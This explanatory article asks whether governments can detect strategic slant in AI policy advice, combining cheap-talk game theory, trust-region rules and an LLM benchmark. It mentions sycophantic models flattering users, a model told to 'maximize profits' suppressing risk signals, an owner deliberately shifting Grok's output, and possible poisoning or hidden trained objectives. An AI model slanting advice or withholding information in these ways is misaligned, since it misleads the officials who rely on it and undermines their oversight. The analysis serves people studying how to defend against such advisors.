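# Can decision makers detect strategic slant in advice from AI systems?

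## Governments, AI advisors and the meaning of strategic slant

Strategic slant in AI advice is a systematic tilt that serves an objective other than the decision maker's own. Since the early 1980s, economists have used game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do, to study what can be learned from a biased expert. In the 2020s, computer scientists began testing language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for many kinds of leanings. The two bodies of work became relevant to the same practical problem when ministers and civil servants started asking chatbots to summarise evidence, compare options and draft policy.

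Governments listened to slanted advice long before AI, both from lobbyists and from experts who overrate the threats in their own field. AI systems differ mainly in reach. One model can advise many departments at once, and officials often rely on it instead of reading the documents themselves. A slant in that model can then appear in every briefing and look like agreement among independent people.

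### How governments use AI for advice

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with AI chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three further ideas, thinks about the answer and starts again, usually four or five times. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that studies automated decisions, describes this habit in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, its survey of Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for the minister's prompts (the questions and instructions a user gives a chatbot), the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his function as minister, which is consistent with his account only if using them to structure his thoughts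 doesn't count as part of that function.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said he tried an AI tool, which he did not name, on his government's "active pension" bill and was astonished by the specific wording it offered. It is less clear whether the Trump administration used AI for the list of tariffs it presented in April 2025. Outside observers worked out a formula that reproduced the numbers and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, along with warnings that it was very crude. AlgorithmWatch says a link between the chatbots and the tariffs cannot be proved.

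Several governments first built their own AI tools for ordinary officials. Switzerland has GovGPT, which runs on a model from Meta, and Hamburg has LLMoin. Britain built Redbox, a secure layer around models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot Chat had become free to many departments. The Cabinet Office is now moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice has a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise. Redbox also depended on outside models, but the government had some control over the layer between the official's question and the model. It has less control over that layer in a finished commercial product.

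Governments differ in their attitudes to officials using AI. Britain's AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI, according to Koopman (2026), *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*. Irish departments allow staff to use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or journalists, according to Hosford (2026), *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*.

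In the United States, governments have begun using AI to help write regulations. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) covered plans in Ohio, Virginia and Congress to revise legal codes on a large scale with AI, and a similar effort by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Proponents said openly that they wanted to use AI for deregulation. By July 2026, concern was growing that AI would make agency decisions harder to explain and defend, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*.

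The most discussed case of late 2026 concerns US president Donald Trump, who in December 2025 spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, during a meeting with Musk in the Oval Office. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the passage in which TIME revealed this on 1 October 2026. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the next month, people celebrated in the streets, and Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". According to *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026), no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The accurate forecast doesn't settle whether the advice was slanted,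 because the public's reaction is one small part of deciding whether to seize a head of state, and there is no public record of what else Grok's answers covered or left out.

That lack of records is typical. The magazine *New Scientist* obtained ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, but received only seven fairly simple questions, such as why small British firms were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious". In Washington, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, demanded that Trump preserve every prompt he had submitted in his official duties, along with the responses, and asked for a briefing by 11 November (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). A White House official told Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law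 requires; a federal court had ordered the administration in May to comply with the Presidential Records Act, according to DRG News (2026). In mid-November Downing Street said that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech for Prime Minister Andy Burnham and that nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*). Without the prompts, an outsider cannot tell whether a briefing is one-sided because of the model or because of the question.

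### A ministry and its advisor

In a simple example, a ministry must decide how strictly to regulate an industry, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (close to a ban), and asks an AI system for a recommendation. The ministry is the *decision maker*, which receives the advice and chooses the action. The AI system is the *advisor*, which has better information about the *state*, the fact that the right action depends on. Here the state is the amount of harm that the industry does without regulation. It is measured on the same scale, so in state 60 a strictness of 60 is best for the ministry.

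*Bias* is the distance between the action the advisor wants and the action that is best for the decision maker. An advisor with a bias of 10 toward leniency wants 50 when 60 is best and 20 when 30 is best. An AI system "wants" an action if training, instructions or tampering have shaped its output to push decisions toward that action, as if someone with that aim had written it. This use of the word implies nothing about feelings or plans.

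### Slant, error, disagreement and falsehood

Suppose the ministry consults the AI on five industries, and the right strictness in each is 60. One AI system recommends 52, 67, 61, 58 and 62. Its errors are random and cancel out, so the average is 60. Another system recommends 51, 49, 53, 48 and 49. Its advice is slanted, with answers that are all too low and average 50. A single answer of 52 would fit either system, so slant is a property of a pattern of advice and can rarely be detected from one document.

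Slant also differs from falsehood. A briefing can contain only true sentences and still be slanted, for instance if it has four paragraphs on compliance costs and one line on injuries. A statement can also be false without being slanted. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), in a letter by Raskin and Garcia, cite a 2026 incident in which the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. The mistake could have started a war, but nothing in their account suggests that the chatbot's output was slanted towards one. Fact-checking would have caught this error, but it would not reveal the slant in the briefing on compliance costs, because every sentence there is true.

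Honest disagreement is harder to distinguish from slant. An advisor that shares the ministry's aims may recommend 50 because it thinks the evidence of harm is weak. It will recommend more when a better study appears, and it can point to the studies it doubts. An AI system may also give jobs more weight than the ministry does. If it discloses that weight, the ministry can substitute its own, but a hidden weight has the same effect on the recommendation as a bias.

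Slant is *strategic* when it serves an objective other than the decision maker's, so the same text can be strategically slanted for one reader and not for another. If an agency head asks an AI system for the case for deregulation and gets it, the slant serves his own objective. If the text then reaches a legislator as a neutral review of the evidence, the legislator has received strategically slanted advice.

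### Where strategic slant comes from

The best-documented source of slant is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, because it is far easier to measure whether someone liked an answer than whether the advice led to a good decision. Models therefore learn to win approval, and the advice that wins approval may not be good policy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively flattering, saying it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. The Japanese technology site TechFeed describes this incident and a 2026 paper in *Science*, in which researchers found that 11 leading models affirmed users' behaviour 49% more than humans did. Participants rated the sycophantic answers more highly.

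Developers and operators also have their own interests. Musk altered Grok to stop it from giving "politically correct" responses, and in July 2025 the chatbot publicly praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The episode is evidence that an owner can deliberately shift a deployed model's political output, though the result was so crude that it was widely noticed. A mild slant in advice on, say, data-centre rules would not attract such attention. It is not known whether any government has received advice slanted in this way. Raskin and Garcia cite Musk's business interests in China, Maduro's ally, as a reason for concern, but they do not identify any answer that those interests shaped.

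An operator is the firm or office that deploys a model and writes its standing instructions. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2026 Annual Conference Report* (2026) describes experimental research in which the instruction to "maximize profits" led a model to suppress risk signals and filter out inconvenient information. A ministry that buys advice through a consultancy would not normally see such an instruction.

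Outside parties might also tamper with a model by planting material in its training data or in the documents it retrieves. This is feasible, but no successful attack on a government's policy advice has been documented. The last source of slant is a goal that the model acquired in training and that neither its developer nor its user intended. Researchers have deliberately trained hidden objectives into test models to study them, but nobody has publicly shown that such an objective tilted the advice a deployed system gave to officials. A competent version of either would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for sycophancy, which tests readily reveal.

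### Constant, tailored and conditional slant

*Constant slant* is the same for every reader. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Levina (2026) discusses how language models asked for business strategy leaned toward fashionable answers, such as long-term over short-term thinking, whatever the company's situation. Better prompts and more detail about the industry did not remove the slant, according to a digest by the staffing firm Kelly Services. The likely cause is that those ideas are popular in the training text, so the slant is probably not strategic. But the answers would look the same if a developer had added the slant for gain. If the ministry's AI system recommends 10 points too little to everyone, officials who compare notes will find that their advice agrees perfectly. To detect the slant, they need to compare the advice with something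 outside the system, such as outcomes or an independent advisor.

*Tailored slant* changes with the reader. A sycophantic system might recommend 45 to an official who has complained about red tape and 75 to a colleague who has mentioned an accident. Comparing answers is a good way to detect this, and so is asking the same question under different names. AlgorithmWatch found cases where naming a different politician reversed the policy that the evidence supposedly favoured. Tailoring need not be strategic, however. The Washington think tank CSIS tested eight models, now old, and found that all of them recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia (*Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*). There is no sign of whose purpose this difference would serve.

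*Conditional slant* appears only on certain topics or occasions. An AI system might give excellent advice on food safety and transport for years and slant its advice only when the subject is its developer's own industry. A good record on other subjects offers no protection, and may do harm by building trust. To find the slant, the ministry has to test the system on the right topic under realistic conditions or examine the model itself.

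### Presence, direction and size

The existence, direction and size of a slant are separate questions, and the ministry can know the answer to one without knowing the others. If it knows only that the AI system is off by 10 points, and that the error is as likely to be upward as downward, it has no reason to adjust the recommendation in either direction and can only rely on it less.

Knowing the direction of the slant helps much more. Suppose the ministry is sure that any slant is toward leniency, but thinks a slant of 0, 10 or 20 points equally likely. If it follows the advice as given, its error will be 0, 10 or 20 points. The average squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily, is then (0 + 100 + 400) / 3, or about 167. If the ministry adds 10 points to every recommendation, the error becomes 10, 0 or 10 points, and the average squared error falls to about 67. This is a 60% reduction,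 achieved without detecting any slanted statement or knowing whether this recommendation was slanted. The drawback is that an honest advisor's recommendation becomes 10 points too strict.

Adding back a known bias works as long as the advisor does not respond to the correction. Take an advisor whose bias is known to be 10 points toward leniency. In state 60, it wants a strictness of 50. If it expects the ministry to add 10, it recommends 40. The ministry should then add 20, so the advisor does best to recommend 30, and so on. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which the advisor's messages are its best response to how the ministry reads them, and the ministry's reading is its best response to those messages. No fixed correction produces an equilibrium here, because each gives the advisor a reason to lower its recommendation by a further 10 points.

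A model whose habits stay the same between versions will not adapt by itself when officials correct for its slant, so a correction based on past advice can work for a while. The correction may stop working when a new version is released, or after further training on officials' reactions that rewards the model for the decisions that follow from its advice.

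## What a single biased advisor can credibly say

No fixed correction for a known bias produces an equilibrium, but a biased advisor can still pass on some information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that such an advisor can credibly report only which of several ranges the true state of the world lies in, and that the ranges become fewer and wider as the bias grows. Theirs is the standard model of *cheap talk*, meaning advice that binds nobody, cannot be directly verified and does not itself affect the advisor's payoff. A chatbot's policy advice comes close to this when officials lack the time or the data to check it.

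### The set-up

The state, s, is a number between 0 and 1, and before hearing any advice the decision maker thinks every value equally likely. A difference of 0.12 is 12 points on the ministry's scale of 0 to 100. The advisor observes s and sends a message. The decision maker reads the message and chooses an action, a, also between 0 and 1.

The decision maker's loss is (a − s)², so the best action is s. The advisor's loss is (a − s − b)², which is lowest when the action is s + b, where b is the bias. Both sides know b and both loss functions. In this model b is positive, so the advisor leans toward strictness. The results for an advisor that leans toward leniency are the same with the scale reversed.

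Because losses are squared, the decision maker's best response to a message is the average of the states in which the advisor would send it. For example, if the advisor sends "high" in every state from 0.5 to 1, the best response is 0.75.

### Why full honesty unravels

If the ministry took every report at face value, an advisor with a bias of 0.12 would report 0.62 when the state is 0.50 and get exactly the action it wants. Honest reporting is therefore not the advisor's best response to a ministry that believes it, so the two strategies do not form an equilibrium.

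An advisor with a small bias can still be fully honest when the facts come in a few distinct levels, because it cannot shade its report by a small amount. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. In state 0, an honest report leads to an action 3/16 below what the advisor wants, while a report of 1/4 leads to an action only 1/16 above that, so the advisor lies. If the bias were smaller than 1/8, the lie would lead to an action further from what the advisor wants than the truth would, so the advisor would be honest. Asking the advisor for a grade from one to four does not make it fully honest if the harm itself varies continuously, because it can still round borderline cases up.

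### Ranges instead of numbers

Suppose the advisor uses only two messages, "low" for states below t and "high" for states above it. After "low", the ministry knows the state is between 0 and t, so it chooses the midpoint, t/2. After "high", it chooses (1 + t)/2.

The advisor will use the two messages as the ministry expects only if it is indifferent between the two actions when the state is exactly t. If it preferred the higher action there, it would also send "high" in states slightly below t, and the boundary would move. The advisor's ideal action in state t is t + b. It is indifferent when this ideal lies halfway between the two available actions:

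t + b = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2]

The solution is t = 1/2 − 2b, so when the bias is 0.25 the boundary reaches 0 and "high" covers the whole scale. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) use this two-message version in *Bayesian Bullshit* and point out that it requires a bias of at most 0.25. An advisor whose bias is a quarter of the scale or more can therefore convey nothing, even though it and the ministry both want stricter rules for more harmful industries.

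With more than two messages, the same condition holds at every boundary. Let the boundaries be t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1, where N is the number of ranges. The advisor's ideal action at each boundary must lie halfway between the midpoints of the ranges on either side:

t_j + b = (t_{j−1} + 2t_j + t_{j+1}) / 4

Rearranging gives

(t_{j+1} − t_j) = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. At the boundary, the advisor is tempted to overstate but is deterred because the upper range is so wide that its midpoint exceeds even the advisor's ideal.

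The lengths of the ranges must add up to 1. If the lowest has length ℓ, the N ranges together have length Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1). Since ℓ must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest possible number is

N = −½ + ½ √(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number.

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium takes this form, however rich the language. The reason is that two actions the advisor can bring about cannot lie too close together. If one message led to 0.50 and another to 0.51, an advisor with a bias of 0.12 would prefer the 0.51 message in every state near 0.50, and the ministry would have no reason to answer the other message with 0.50. A longer or more eloquent briefing doesn't change this unless it contains something the ministry can check. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected incorrect statements in the original proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and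 Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, but the theorem stands.

### A bias of 0.12 worked through

With b = 0.12, 2bN(N − 1) is 0.48 for two ranges and 1.44 for three. Only the first is below 1, so the advisor can use at most two messages. The boundary is 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26, and the ministry responds with 0.13 to "low" and 0.63 to "high".

In state 0.26, the advisor's preferred action is 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both of the available actions, 0.13 and 0.63. In state 0.20, its preferred action is 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so it sends "low". In state 0.30, its preferred action is 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it sends "high". The ministry would have preferred "low" in that case, because 0.30 is much closer to 0.13 than to 0.63. The same conflict arises in every state between 0.26 and 0.38.

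Within a range of length L, the average squared error is L²/12. Each range has probability L, so the ministry's expected loss is (0.26³ + 0.74³) / 12, or 0.0352. The last column of the table shows the typical error, measured as the square root of the expected loss, in points on the ministry's scale.

| What the advisor conveys | Decision maker's loss | Advisor's loss | Decision maker's typical error |
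|---|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 0 | 0.0144 | 0 points |
| "Low" or "high" | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 19 points |
| Nothing (the ministry chooses 0.5) | 0.0833 | 0.0977 | 29 points |

The biased advisor is worth consulting, because its single word removes about 58% of the loss the ministry would suffer without advice. But a bias of 12 points leaves a typical error of 19 points, mostly because the advisor can no longer convey detail.

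The advisor's loss is always the ministry's loss plus b², so the advisor would also gain from a reputation for exact honesty. It cannot earn that reputation on its own, because once the ministry believes its reports, it does better by exaggerating. The ministry could commit to adopting whatever the advisor recommends. It would then accept the slant in full, but its loss would be at most 0.0144, less than half its loss when it interprets the advice sceptically.

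### Smaller biases and the risk of no information

An advisor with a bias of 0.01, or 1 point, cannot credibly convey an exact figure, but it can convey which of seven ranges the figure falls in. The boundaries between the ranges lie at about 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514 and 0.737. The lowest range is 2 points wide and the highest is 26 points wide. The ministry's expected loss falls to 0.0033, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6 points.

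Advice that goes against an advisor's known leaning is more useful to officials, because the ranges widen in the direction of the leaning. An advisor that leans toward strictness can be precise when it reports little harm but only vague when it reports a lot. For an advisor that leans toward leniency by 12 points, the boundary is at 74. If it reports that the harm is above 74, the ministry should choose 87, with an error of at most 13 points. If it reports less, the ministry should choose 37 and may be wrong by as much as 37 points.

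The two sides may not reach the most informative equilibrium. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the advisor's messages are unrelated to the state and the ministry ignores them. An official and an AI system would be in such an equilibrium if the official dismissed everything the system produced and the system therefore had no reason to be accurate. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the advisor learns the state, both sides are better off in the equilibrium with the most ranges.

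Later work gave a reason to expect the more informative outcome. Wolitzky describes a condition that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008, which is that an advisor in the lowest possible state should not wish it could prove that the state is the lowest. An advisor that leans toward strictness has no motive to pretend that there is no harm, so its admission that there is none ought to be credible. With a bias of 0.12, the advisor in state 0 wants an action of 0.12. If the ministry ignores advice, it chooses 0.5, and the advisor would rather confess and get 0, so babbling fails the condition. With the two messages above, the advisor in state 0 already gets 0.13 and has no wish to confess. The argument relies on the ministry knowing the direction of the bias.

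### What knowing the bias makes possible

A ministry that knows b responds to each message with the average of the states in which the advisor sends it, so its errors cancel out on average. With b = 0.12, it chooses 0.13 in 26% of cases and 0.63 in 74%, and the average action is 0.5, the same as the average state. The advisor raises policy in some states and lowers it in others, but does not raise it overall.

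The ministry also doesn't catch the advisor in a lie, because when the message means "the harm is above 0.26", the harm is above 0.26. Srivastava and colleagues use Sobel's term "lies of omission" for messages like this, which are true but leave out what the advisor knows. The message is imprecise, but an honest advisor with poor data would be just as imprecise. Vague advice from an AI system is therefore weak evidence of slant, unless the ministry has another reason to think the system had better information.

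### When the bias is unknown

A ministry that uses a commercial AI system usually doesn't know the system's bias, b. Suppose the system always recommends the true state plus b, and it recommends 0.62. The state could be 0.62 with no bias, 0.60 with a bias of 0.02, or 0.50 with a bias of 0.12. Because one number can't determine two unknowns, the ministry can't tell which is right from the recommendation alone, however carefully it reads it.

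Assigning probabilities to the possible biases does not help the ministry detect slant either. Suppose it considers a bias of 0 and a bias of 0.12 equally likely, and every state equally likely. A recommendation of 0.62 is then as probable from a biased system in state 0.50 as from an unbiased one in state 0.62, so reading it teaches the ministry nothing about the bias. The ministry's best action is 0.56, which will be either 0.06 too high or 0.06 too low.

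Without prior knowledge of the harm, an official can learn about the advisor's bias only from recommendations near the ends of the scale. A recommendation of 0.05 rules out a bias of 0.12, because the true harm would have to be negative, and a recommendation of 1.05 would reveal a bias because it is above the top of the scale. An official who is already confident that the harm is near 0.50 also has reason to suspect a recommendation of 0.62. But this requires a good independent estimate, and ministries seek advice mostly on questions where they don't have one.

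Research on company accounts makes the same distinction between known and unknown motives. Duke University's *Costly misreporting* (2025), a set of teaching slides, describes a manager who knows a firm's true value, v, and reports v + b at a personal cost of ½cb². If the share price rises one for one with the report, the manager exaggerates until the cost of adding another unit equals the gain, at b = 1/c. Investors who know c subtract 1/c and recover v exactly, so the false report doesn't deceive them. A fixed correction works here, unlike in cheap talk, because the rising cost of lying stops the exaggeration from escalating.

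Investors lose this ability when they do not know what the manager wants. In a model by Fischer and Verrecchia, summarised in Nguyen's *Reporting Bias* (2015), they can subtract only the exaggeration they expect on average, which is too much for some managers and too little for others. If training makes a language model less likely to state outright falsehoods, this may act like a cost of lying and limit its exaggeration. Officials would still need a source other than the message to learn how large the exaggeration is.

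Even a slight doubt about the advisor's motives rules out full revelation, as Morgan and Stocken (2003) showed for financial analysts in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*. Requiring advisors to disclose their bias can backfire. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that in many settings both sides do better when the bias stays hidden, because a strongly biased advisor can then communicate more precisely. Knowing b helps the ministry interpret a given message, but it can also change which messages the advisor sends.

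### Comparisons that a biased advisor can make honestly

The model so far has a single scale. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) showed that even a strongly biased advisor may be able to give honest advice when there are several questions at once.

Suppose an AI system is slanted toward as little regulation as possible, whatever the facts. If the ministry asks how much harm one industry does, the system will always give the answer that leads to the loosest rules, so the ministry learns nothing. Suppose the ministry instead asks which of two industries does more harm. If each harm is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two are unrelated, the greater harm averages 2/3 and the lesser averages 1/3. The ministry uses these averages to set how strictly it regulates each industry. Total strictness is 1 whichever industry the system names, so the system gains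 nothing by lying. The ministry's expected loss per industry falls by a third, from 0.0833 without advice to 0.0556.

This works only if the ministry knows how the advisor weighs one industry against the other. If the system's developer has four times as much at stake in the first industry, the system will always name the second as more harmful. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that another comparison would still be credible, but the ministry would need to know the four-to-one ratio to construct it. Wolitzky raises a further doubt. The advisor is truthful only because it is exactly indifferent between the answers, so a small hidden preference could determine its answer instead of the facts. A comparative question is therefore useful against a general slant toward leniency, but not against a hidden interest in one of the options.

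### Language models in the advisor's role

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models behave as the theory predicts. The prompt in each trial contained the state to six decimal places, the bias, the loss rules and a request for one short message to the decision maker. A statistical procedure called the decoder played the decision maker. It learned which action to take for each message by comparing messages with the true states in other trials.

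The experiment began with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They tested each model on the same 200 states at five levels of bias. One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed accuracy and honesty. The study used 39,569 model calls, including those for two later variants.

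The researchers measured how much a message reveals about which twentieth of the scale the state lies in. A score of 1 means the message reveals it completely, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The table compares the models' average scores with those of the most informative equilibrium. It leaves out Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4% of calls.

| Bias | Most ranges possible | Informativeness in theory | Informativeness of the models |
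|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models became less informative as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. But they revealed far more than the theory allows, 4.5 times as much at a bias of 0.12. Human volunteers in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

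The models reported the state plus the bias rather than a range. In state 0.50 with a bias of 0.12, a typical message would be "0.62". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum. It made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or the model's own payoff.

Anyone who knows the bias can undo this exaggeration by subtracting it. The decoder learned the size of the shift without being told the bias, by comparing the messages with the true states. It recovered the state almost exactly, so the models' loss was about b², the same as if they had reported honestly. But a ministry is not told the bias and does not know the true state when it makes its decision.

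An official who takes the exaggerated "0.62" at face value, however, chooses exactly the action that the advisor wants. The official's loss is then 0.0144, which is less than the 0.0352 that a perfectly rational decision maker suffers with a perfectly strategic advisor. An AI system that exaggerates by a constant amount is therefore a better advisor than the theory suggests, even for officials who never notice the slant.

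### What happened when the models knew the theory

In one later variant, the prompt specified that the equilibrium consists of ranges and how many there are. The reasoning models then often produced the right ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four older models almost never did.

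Adopting the ranges increased the models' own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The decoder had already learned how to interpret each model's messages, so a precise message gave the model a loss of only b², or 0.0144 at a bias of 0.12, whereas the two-range strategy would give it a loss of 0.0496. The ranges are stable when both sides are adjusting to each other, but they are not the best strategy against a reader who can decode anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models are too honest to be strategic, because it did not include a situation in which vagueness would have helped them.

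The models may also have remembered the ranges rather than worked them out, since the formula is a textbook result and very likely in their training data. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the models a number of ranges that was two too high and mathematically impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated a range from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, while the other models did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 mostly used the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9", so it may have succeeded earlier by filling in a formula for whatever number it received.

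### An error in reading the messages

The researchers' first analysis of these variants gave the wrong answer because their decoder treated the first number in each message as a point on a single scale. This worked for bare numbers such as "0.62", but when the models reported ranges, the decoder converted "Interval 7" to 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 to 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-range equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the analysis classified it as an advisor that distinguished only two ranges, with an informativeness of 0.170.

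A second error compounded the first. The method for counting ranges penalised each additional range so heavily that it could never find more than two. The researchers corrected the penalty and wrote separate rules for numbers, ranges and labels. GPT-5.5's measured informativeness then rose to 0.540, close to the theoretical 0.529. They also added a check that uses no statistical estimation. It searches each message for a range and compares it with the correct ones.

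A ministry that tests an AI system for slant could make a similar mistake. If the software that scores thousands of briefings scores one style of answer incorrectly, the results may show vagueness or slant that is not there. Reading a sample of the raw answers would quickly expose the error.

### Prompted bias and trained slant

The benchmark provides good evidence of what models do when a prompt assigns them a bias, but much weaker evidence about slant that a model acquires in training. The prompt gave each model the state and the bias as two separate numbers, and most of the models' behaviour amounts to adding them. A slanted model in a ministry would receive no such numbers. Its training may have affected how it weighs studies or which harms it counts, so that the slant enters its estimate of the state. Asking such a model to report its estimate honestly would not remove the slant, and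 decision makers may not be able to correct for it by subtracting a constant amount.

The models also had no real incentive to exaggerate, because their payoff was a formula in the prompt and no later training rewarded them for a higher action. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2024) in which simple learning agents played the Crawford-Sobel game repeatedly and tended to become less informative as the bias grew. A language model trained this way might learn to be vague when vagueness increases its reward, or to exaggerate by different amounts on different topics. Subtracting a constant would not correct either problem.

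## Using advice when the advisor may or may not be aligned

A ministry that licenses an AI system may know only that the system is probably honest and, if it isn't, could be steering policy in any direction. The ministry can't correct for a bias it knows so little about, but it still has to choose how far a report should move its decision. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, derive the best cautious rule, which is to accept moderate reports as they stand and read extreme ones as less extreme. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study the earlier choice of what information to give the AI. These methods limit the damage from undetected slant, but they don't detect it.

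### The worst-case rule

In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the advisor reports a belief, such as a 70% chance that a chemical is harmful. With probability α, the *alignment probability*, the advisor is aligned and reports what it believes. Otherwise it is misaligned and can report anything. The official knows α but can't tell which kind of advisor produced the report.

The official picks a rule for turning reports into actions and scores each possible rule like this:

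score = α × (expected payoff from truthful reports) + (1 − α) × (expected payoff from the most damaging reports)

In the second term, the advisor knows the rule and exploits it as fully as possible. Dworczak and Smolin use this worst case because the official can't rule out any particular output; they don't claim that misaligned AI systems behave this way. If α is right, the official is guaranteed an expected payoff of at least the score, whatever a misaligned system does.

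They proved that the best rule always has the same form. The official takes reports at face value within a *trust region*, a range of beliefs around what she thought beforehand. She replaces a report outside the region with the belief on the region's edge that would lead to the best action if the report were true.

The official treats extreme reports as if they were at the edge of the region because a misaligned advisor has most reason to send them. A report of near-certainty may come from an honest advisor with strong evidence or from a misaligned one trying to cause a large error. Averaging over these two possibilities gives a more moderate belief, which is the edge of the region. A misaligned advisor gains less from reports inside the region, so in equilibrium only aligned advisors send them and the official can believe them. In cheap talk with a constant bias, by contrast, even moderate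 advice is vague. The official also doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance, because following it is the best response to each report.

### A two-state example

Suppose a chemical is either harmless (state 0) or harmful (state 1). The ministry thinks the two equally likely, and the advisor knows which is true. The ministry chooses a strictness between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared difference between the strictness and the state. Without advice, it chooses 0.5 and its loss is 0.25.

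Let the alignment probability be 0.8. The worst misaligned advisor reports the opposite of the truth, so a report of "harmful" is right with probability 0.8. The ministry's best response is a strictness of 0.8, and its best response to "harmless" is 0.2. The trust region runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and the expected loss is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

The table compares this with other responses to "harmful". The responses to "harmless" mirror them.

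| Strictness after "harmful" | Loss with an aligned advisor | Loss with the worst misaligned advisor | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignore the report) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 (edge of the trust region) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 (full trust) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

If the probability α that the advisor is aligned is at least 0.5, the expected loss under the best rule is α(1 − α). This loss is 0.09 when α is 0.9 and 0.24 when α is 0.6. When α is 0.5, the loss is 0.25, the same as without advice.

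When α is below one half, the ministry can't rely on doing the opposite of whatever the advisor reports, because a misaligned advisor need not lie every time. If α is 0.3, a misaligned advisor can lie five times out of seven, and each report is then equally likely to be right or wrong, so it carries no information.

### The trust region on a scale

Most regulatory questions have more than two possible answers. Suppose every level of harm on the ministry's scale of 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the advisor knows the exact level. If the probability that the advisor is aligned is 0.8, the trust region runs from about 33 to 67. The ministry follows a recommendation of 60 exactly and treats a recommendation of 90 as 67.

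An official who fully trusts a system that is 80% likely to be honest could end up worse off, on average, than one who ignores it. The worst misaligned advisor reports 0 whenever the harm is above 50 and 100 whenever it is below. If a misaligned advisor does this, the expected loss is 0.117 with full trust, 0.083 if the official ignores the advice, and 0.059 with the trust region, using the 0 to 1 scale of the loss formulas.

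The region widens slowly as the probability of alignment rises. It runs from 24 to 76 when that probability is 0.9, and from 8 to 92 when it is 0.99.

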